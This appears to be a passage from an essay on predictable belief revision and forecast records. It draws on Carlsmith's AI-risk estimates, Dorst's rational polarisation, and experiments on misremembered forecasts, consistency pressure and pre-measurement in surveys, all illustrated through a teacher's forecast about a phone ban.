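He accepts that a forecaster can reasonably expect to revise in a particular direction. In one of his examples, someone is 80% sure that a future model will be alarmingly capable. She would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and at 10% if it isn't, so her present figure should be 42%. That figure will probably rise by 8 points, but there is a one in five chance that it will fall by 32.

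The mistake arises when she misjudges how she will react. She might guess beforehand that an alarming model would raise her forecast only to 20%, which gives a present figure of 18%. If seeing it would in fact raise her forecast to 50%, her figures are inconsistent, and someone could exploit them with a Dutch book like van Fraassen's.

Carlsmith thinks he made this error himself. In an earlier report, he estimated a 5% risk of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then. Together these imply a risk of about 8% if such AI is built. He realised that he would be more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant once he was facing such systems. If he expected to put the risk at 20% at that point, for example, his original figure should have been at least 13%.

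But fear isn't always a response to evidence. Carlsmith acknowledges that someone with a phobia of flying, who knows she will think a crash more likely once she is on board, shouldn't raise her estimate beforehand. On AI he mostly trusts his future self, who will have seen more, and he says he would also do so if that self turned out to be less afraid. That trust is a judgment about his own reliability, which Briggs's correction for expected error can quantify.

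A run of surprises can also look like a predictable error. One commenter on the essay mentions work by the economists Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson on interest-rate forecasts in financial markets, which seem to change predictably. Suppose investors think rates will probably return to their old level, but rates fall for twenty years. The investors will repeatedly revise their forecasts downwards, and each revision may be reasonable given what they knew. Their errors would balance out over all the histories they thought possible, but only one of those histories happened. Similarly, Nordhaus's 50 correlations are probably weaker evidence of bad forecasting than 50 independent results would be, because the same surprises can affect forecasts of both economic growth and oil prices.

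### Whether a foreseeable revision can be rational

Carlsmith treats a predictable average change as a mistake to correct. The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that it can be rational, and that political polarisation is sometimes an example. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a critical reply, quotes several of his cases. In one, Dorst had books by Thomas Piketty and Steven Pinker on his shelf, and could easily predict that reading Pinker would make him more optimistic about the economic system and reading Piketty would make him less optimistic.

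In another case, Nathan is about to take an interest in American politics. He is 50% confident that abortion is wrong and 50% confident that guns increase safety. He sees no connection between the two claims, so he is 50% confident that they are both true or both false. He also knows that most politically engaged Americans accept both or reject both. If he ends up 80% confident of each, still seeing no connection, his confidence that they are both true or both false will be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. It will also be 68% if he ends up 20% confident of each. He can therefore foresee that this confidence will rise, even though he can't tell which side he will join.

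A Bayesian could answer that Nathan should already suspect a connection. If one party is right about abortion, perhaps it has better judgment and is more likely to be right about guns. That would justify starting somewhat above 50%, but he would need a strong reason to think the parties' positions on such different subjects were that closely linked. It seems more likely that his social circle will influence him on both questions. In that case, the predicted rise is a reason to distrust his future opinions.

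Dorst argues that such a change could be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that a person can't be sure how to interpret it. In his example, Haley has seven seconds to decide whether a string of letters and blanks can be completed to make an English word. "P_A_ET" can ("planet"), but "P_G_ER" can't. A fair coin decides whether she gets a string with a solution, and when there is one, she finds it half the time.

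If Haley finds a word, she knows the string has a solution. If she doesn't, there may be no word, or she may have missed it. Dorst suggests that strings with a solution look slightly more like words, and that she should respond to this resemblance even though she can't be sure she is seeing it.

| What happens | Probability | Credence by Bayes' rule | Credence in Dorst's model |
|---|---|---|---|
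| There is a word and she finds it | 1/4 | 100% | 100% |
| There is a word and she misses it | 1/4 | 33% | 67% |
| There is no word | 1/2 | 33% | 33% |
| Average | | 50% | 58% |

In Dorst's model, Haley can expect her credence to rise from 50% to 58% on average, simply from searching.

The critical reply objects that the model doesn't specify what Haley observes. If she notices that a string looks like a word, that is evidence, and she can decide beforehand how much weight to give it. If she notices nothing, the second and third rows look the same to her, so she should have the same credence in both. Either way, the average returns to 50%. The reply accepts that people's beliefs will often drift predictably in practice, because nobody can keep track of every possible piece of evidence, but it treats the drift as a sign of flawed reasoning.

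One commenter on the reply proposed two bets that would exploit the drift. Suppose Haley expects her credence that there is a word to average 52% after the search. The commenter would buy a $1 bet on a word from her now for 50 cents. He would also buy the right to a $1 bet against a word after the search, for the 48 cents she expects that bet to be worth. He would pay 98 cents in total and collect a dollar whether or not there is a word. Haley could refuse to sell the second bet, but she would then have to explain why she wants more for it than she expects it to be worth.

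The objection persuasively describes what an ideal reasoner would do with well-defined evidence. Dorst's example is still useful to less ideal reasoners, because much real evidence resembles the word search. Suppose the teacher thinks there is a 50% chance that the phone ban has reduced bullying at her new school. If it has, she expects an even chance that a pupil will tell her so by Christmas, and if it hasn't, she is sure that nobody will. A pupil's report would settle the question. If nobody says anything, her credence should fall to 33%, but nothing on any particular day will prompt her to lower it. If she stays at 50% until someone speaks up, her expected credence at Christmas is 62.5%. To prevent this, she could write on her card in September that she will lower her credence to 33% if she has heard nothing by Christmas.

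## What writing down a forecast does to later belief

Writing a number down may change the belief, though all of these checks assume it doesn't. A record could help people learn from their mistakes, but it could also make them cling to their old answers. In that second case, the small revision the teacher finds in July would be partly an effect of her card. Researchers have found some evidence for both effects.

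### Forecasts people forgot they had got wrong

Fischhoff and Beyth suspected that people who misremember their predictions learn less from them, but they had no evidence of a causal link. In *Why Don't We Learn to Accurately Forecast Feelings?* (2010), Meyvis, Ratner and Levav tested the idea on predictions about emotions. People tend to overestimate how long a disappointment will upset them, even after many disappointments.

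In one study, students predicted how happy they would be five days after the Super Bowl if their team lost, and the researchers analysed the answers of 19 fans of the losing team. In another, 73 supporters of John McCain predicted how they would feel about the 2008 presidential election a week after it, if Barack Obama won. In a third, students predicted how much they would enjoy a jellybean of a middling flavour just after eating their favourite flavour and just after their least favourite. When they ate the jellybeans a month later, the flavour they ate first affected their enjoyment much less than they had expected.

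| | Predicted | Experienced | Recalled prediction | Share of the error hidden by memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness after the Super Bowl (1 to 7) | 3.95 | 4.89 | 4.47 | 55% |
| Feelings about Obama's victory (1 to 9) | 1.89 | 2.73 | 2.44 | 65% |
| Difference made by the previous jellybean | 29.8 | 10.3 | 12.4 | 89% |

On average, the football fans' predictions were too gloomy by 0.94 points. From the predictions they remembered making, they would have put the error at only 0.42 points.

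Participants' present feelings seem to have shaped their memories of how they had expected to feel. In June 2008, the researchers asked 52 students how happy they had expected to be if Obama won the Democratic nomination. Students listening to cheerful Mozart recalled expecting, on average, 6.75 out of 9, and those listening to sombre Mahler recalled 5.54. In The Christian Science Monitor's *People are bad at predicting their emotions*, Tom Meyvis said that people reconstruct their old feelings from their current ones, though it is tempting to think of remembering as "opening a little drawer".

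Meyvis and his co-authors then tested whether the errors in memory affected learning. Forty students named an important purchase they were considering and predicted how happy they would be at the end of the term with and without it. Buying it made no detectable difference to their happiness. Students who remembered their predictions fairly accurately lowered their general belief that purchases affect happiness by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. Those who remembered them badly lowered it by only 0.27 points, although they had tended to make larger forecasting errors and so had more to learn. The link between memory and learning fell just short of statistical significance, and some other difference between the students could explain it.

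The jellybean study is better evidence because the researchers chose who would see their old predictions. After all the students had eaten and rated the jellybeans, 22 found their original forecasts on top of the next set of papers, supposedly to keep each person's materials together. The other 31 did not. Everyone then made the same kind of prediction about ice cream. Students who had seen their old forecasts expected the previous flavour to matter 31.8 points less than they had with jellybeans, while the others reduced their prediction by only 11.9 points.

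That comparison probably overstates the reminder's effect. The published averages imply that the reminded students started with more extreme predictions, about 41 points compared with 30, so their predictions had more room to fall. Their ice cream predictions averaged about 9 points and the other group's about 18. This 9-point gap is still substantial, since the reminded students' predictions were close to what people had experienced with jellybeans, but it is less than half the 20-point difference between the two groups' reductions.

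Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, question whether people are as bad at predicting their feelings as this research implies. They propose that people can predict how strongly they will feel about an event, and that some of the apparent error comes from misinterpreting questions about their feelings in general. This criticism applies most to the Super Bowl and purchase studies, which asked about general happiness, whereas the election study asked how people would feel about the result and the jellybean study asked about a taste.

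Meyvis and colleagues also suggest that misremembering a forecast could help in one case, when the next forecast is about exactly the same experience, because the false memory is closer to the truth than the real prediction was. They expect this to be rare, since people face similar experiences more often than identical ones.

The jellybean eaters could learn from their old forecasts because eating the jellybeans had just shown them how wrong those forecasts were. A year at one school won't show the teacher how wrong her 30% was. If she wants the same benefit, her card should also include predictions she can check at the end of the year, such as the 52% chance that her own classes do better, or how much she expects to dislike confiscating phones.

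### A first estimate that was hard to give up

The jellybean reminder moved people away from their old answers, but the economists Armin Falk and Florian Zimmermann found in *Preferences for Consistency* (2011) that writing down an answer can make people less likely to revise it. In their experiment, 54 people, mostly students, estimated the number of peas in a bowl and earned more if they were accurate.

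Twenty-eight of them wrote down an estimate, which an experimenter came over to record. They were then told that an earlier group's average estimate was 2,615 and that such averages are often close to the truth, and they could revise their own estimates. The other 26 looked at the bowl for about as long but gave no estimate until they had seen the earlier group's average. Nobody knew beforehand that they would be shown this average.

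There were 3,000 peas, so anyone who copied 2,615 would have earned €9 out of a possible €10. People who had written down a first estimate gave final estimates significantly further from 2,615 than the others did, and earned less. With groups this small, a difference has to be roughly half a standard deviation to reach statistical significance, and small experiments that reach it tend to overstate the true effect. The version published later, *Information Processing and Commitment* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2018), describes the loss of accuracy as substantial.

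A similar effect could distort the teacher's comparison. Suppose having written 30% makes her respond to the exam results at half strength, so she treats a likelihood ratio of 2 as about 1.4. Her probability will rise to 38% instead of 46%. When she opens the drawer, she will see a rise of 8 points and may conclude the results were less persuasive than she had expected.

#### Why people stick to their answers

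Falk and Zimmermann think people want to appear consistent because others take consistency as a sign of ability. To test this, they asked people to estimate how many times the letter "e" appeared in each of two texts, and everyone knew the number was the same in both. Other participants, acting as employers, then each chose one of two estimators for a further task, knowing only how far apart each estimator's two answers were. Three quarters of the employers picked the more consistent estimator.

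The estimators seem to have anticipated this. Their two answers differed by 17 on average, compared with 54 in a group that had no employers to impress. People with consistent answers tended to be more accurate in that group, but consistency had no significant link to accuracy among people competing to be chosen. So if the teacher has announced her 30% to the staff room and still says 30% in July, her colleagues learn less about the forecast's accuracy from her consistency than they might think.

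Keeping a written forecast in a drawer may not remove the pressure to stick to it, even though nobody else sees it. Falk and Zimmermann's model also allows for people who want to look consistent to themselves, and their 2018 article attributes the effect to "an internal desire to act consistently". They accept that discomfort at contradicting oneself and reluctance to think the problem through again probably contribute too. People who had worked out an estimate may also have had more reason to trust their own judgment than people who had only looked at the bowl. That could justify some resistance to the figure of 2,615, but it doesn't easily explain why their final answers were less accurate.

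### Separating the question from the experience

An experiment with an ordinary control group can't detect this problem if everyone in it answers the question beforehand. In 1949 the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed adding two groups that answer only at the end. In this Solomon four-group design, chance decides who has the experience and, separately, who answers the question first. With invented numbers for phone bans, the results might look like this:

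| Group | Records a credence in September | Works under a ban | September average | July average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 30% | 42% |
| B | Yes | No | 30% | 34% |
| C | No | Yes | – | 42% |
| D | No | No | – | 32% |

A year under a ban raised the July average by 8 points (42 − 34) among teachers who had answered in September and by 10 points (42 − 32) among those who hadn't. Answering beforehand therefore made the ban's effect look a fifth smaller.

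Recording a credence also affected belief even without a ban. Teachers in that condition ended 2 points higher than those who had not recorded one, perhaps because the question led them to notice articles about phones. This explains why groups A and C both finish at 42%. Someone who compared only those two groups would wrongly conclude that the September question had no effect, because its two effects on belief cancelled out.

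The design needs a large sample. If teachers' July credences have a standard deviation of 20 points, and researchers use only the July answers, they need about 3,100 teachers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 8 and 10. Smaller studies will usually miss the effect, even if it is real.

### What the surveys found

Political scientists have often avoided asking people's opinions before an experiment, for fear that people would then stick to their answers. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, found in six studies that asking both before and afterwards tended to give the same results as asking only afterwards, with much greater precision. They encouraged other researchers to ask beforehand too, and many did.

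In a larger test, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) found a small distortion, reported in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*. They ran six experiments in each of three samples, with 13,163 American adults in total. In three of the experiments, some people answered the same question before and after receiving information, and others answered only afterwards, as in Solomon's design. In the other three, some people answered two differently worded versions of a question, and others answered only one.

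In one experiment, researchers told some people that foreign aid makes up about 1% of the federal budget. In one sample, this raised support for foreign aid by 11.1 points on a 100-point scale among people who hadn't already been asked about their support, but by only 6.8 points among those who had. Most of the differences were smaller, and in one case asking twice made the effect considerably larger. Across all 18 comparisons, effects were 20% smaller on average when people answered twice (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 28.5%).

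If a fifth of the teacher's revision disappeared in this way, her estimate would rise from 30% to about 43% instead of 46%. That error is small compared with the errors people make without a record. The students who read an opposing article about spanking, for example, were unaware of about three quarters of their change of opinion.

The earlier null result is not strong evidence against a distortion of this size. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, used data from one of Clifford and colleagues' experiments to show how much a standard check can miss. Each person had rated government spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor", in random order, on a three-point scale. They deliberately lowered the second answer in the data by 0.20 points for everyone who had seen "welfare" first. This change was nearly three quarters as large as the wording effect (about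 0.28 points), yet the check found no significant sign that the first question had affected the second.

None of these researchers advises against asking twice. Jordan and colleagues found that it typically halved the standard error, and they think this is usually worth slightly shrinking the measured effect. Their revised paper, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, reports the same shrinkage and still recommends the design for many purposes. Liu and Zhang also endorse asking twice, provided researchers explain why any carryover should be small and report how much carryover would overturn their conclusions.

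### What may reconcile the results

Whether the old answer is in view could explain much of the difference between the two experiments. The pea counters revised their estimates on the same sheet of paper, so they had to change a number they could see. The jellybean eaters saw their old answers only after rating the experience, and they then predicted something new, so they could accept that the old forecast was wrong without having to change it.

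Many survey respondents did not remember their earlier answers, so they could hardly have tried to be consistent with them. In Jordan and colleagues' before-and-after experiments, half of the people whose answers changed said their opinion had stayed the same, and another 11% thought it had moved in the opposite direction. Asking beforehand reduced the effect by 54% among people who correctly perceived whether they had changed, compared with an insignificant 2% among everyone else.

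This fits the idea that remembering the old answer causes the resistance, but the comparison is partly circular, because it is easier to be right about having stayed the same than about having changed. By my calculation from the published percentages, about 83% of the accurate group had given the same answer twice, compared with about 42% of the others. Sorting by accuracy therefore puts most of the people whom the information didn't sway in the accurate group, so the information would seem to have less effect there even if memory played no part. Jordan and colleagues also warn about this.

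A longer interval should help if memory is the cause, but the surveys provide little evidence either way. Putting more questions between the two answers made the shrinkage very slightly worse, but respondents gave both answers in a single sitting, only minutes apart. The teacher will wait ten months, and the Nixon study suggests that having stated a number will do little to keep her memory of it accurate. This makes her recalled prior less reliable, but her earlier number may also have less influence on her July credence.

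Privacy probably helps too, but only to a limited extent. The pea counters knew that an experimenter had seen their estimates, and the letter counters became more consistent when somebody was judging them. The survey respondents had much less of an audience, but their answers still moved less when they had answered before. Tetlock asked experts to commit themselves openly to make it harder for them to rationalise their mistakes, but the same openness may make them more reluctant to revise. A person who wants to prove that she hasn't altered her record can give a colleague a sealed copy without revealing the number.

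The experiments also differed in the evidence people received. The taste of the jellybeans contradicted the forecast directly, whereas the figure of 2,615 was only other people's opinion, which a pea counter could dismiss. Most evidence on a contested question is easier to dismiss than something one has tasted, so in this respect the teacher is more like the pea counters. None of these experiments varied privacy, delay and the visibility of the old answer together, so nobody yet knows how much each contributes.

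### When to look at the old answer

The teacher should not look at her forecast until July, because each time she checks it, she refreshes her memory of it and gives herself another chance to defend it.

In July, she should write down her credence, then the September credence as she remembers it, and only then turn the card over. If she looked first, her July figure could shift towards the 30%, and she could no longer test her memory.

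There is less evidence that she must state her present belief before trying to recall the old one. Meyvis and colleagues asked some McCain supporters how they felt before asking them to recall their prediction, and reversed the order for others. Recall error was about the same in both groups. This suggests that writing the July credence first won't make her memory noticeably worse. Writing it first could also make the July credence more reliable, because she won't have just tried to recall the older number.

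After turning the card over, she may want to change her July answer, and sometimes she should. Her notes might remind her of a good argument about enforcement, and forgetting it was no reason to become more confident in phone bans. But she should write the new figure and her reason beside the July one, and leave the original as it was. If her only reason is that 46% looks like a big jump from 30%, she is doing what the pea counters did.

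She can also use her wish for consistency to encourage revision. Suppose she writes in September that she will move to 46% if her classes do better and to 12.5% if they don't. Staying at 30% would then contradict what she wrote. No experiment described here tested whether such commitments work, and she would need to reconsider them if she learned that her likelihoods had been naive. She should reread the commitments only after writing down her July credence, or she may copy the answer from them.

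The card is worth reading again before she makes a similar forecast. If the school plans to ban smartwatches next, she can first look up what she expected of the phone ban. The students in the jellybean study also saw their old predictions between one experience and the next forecast.
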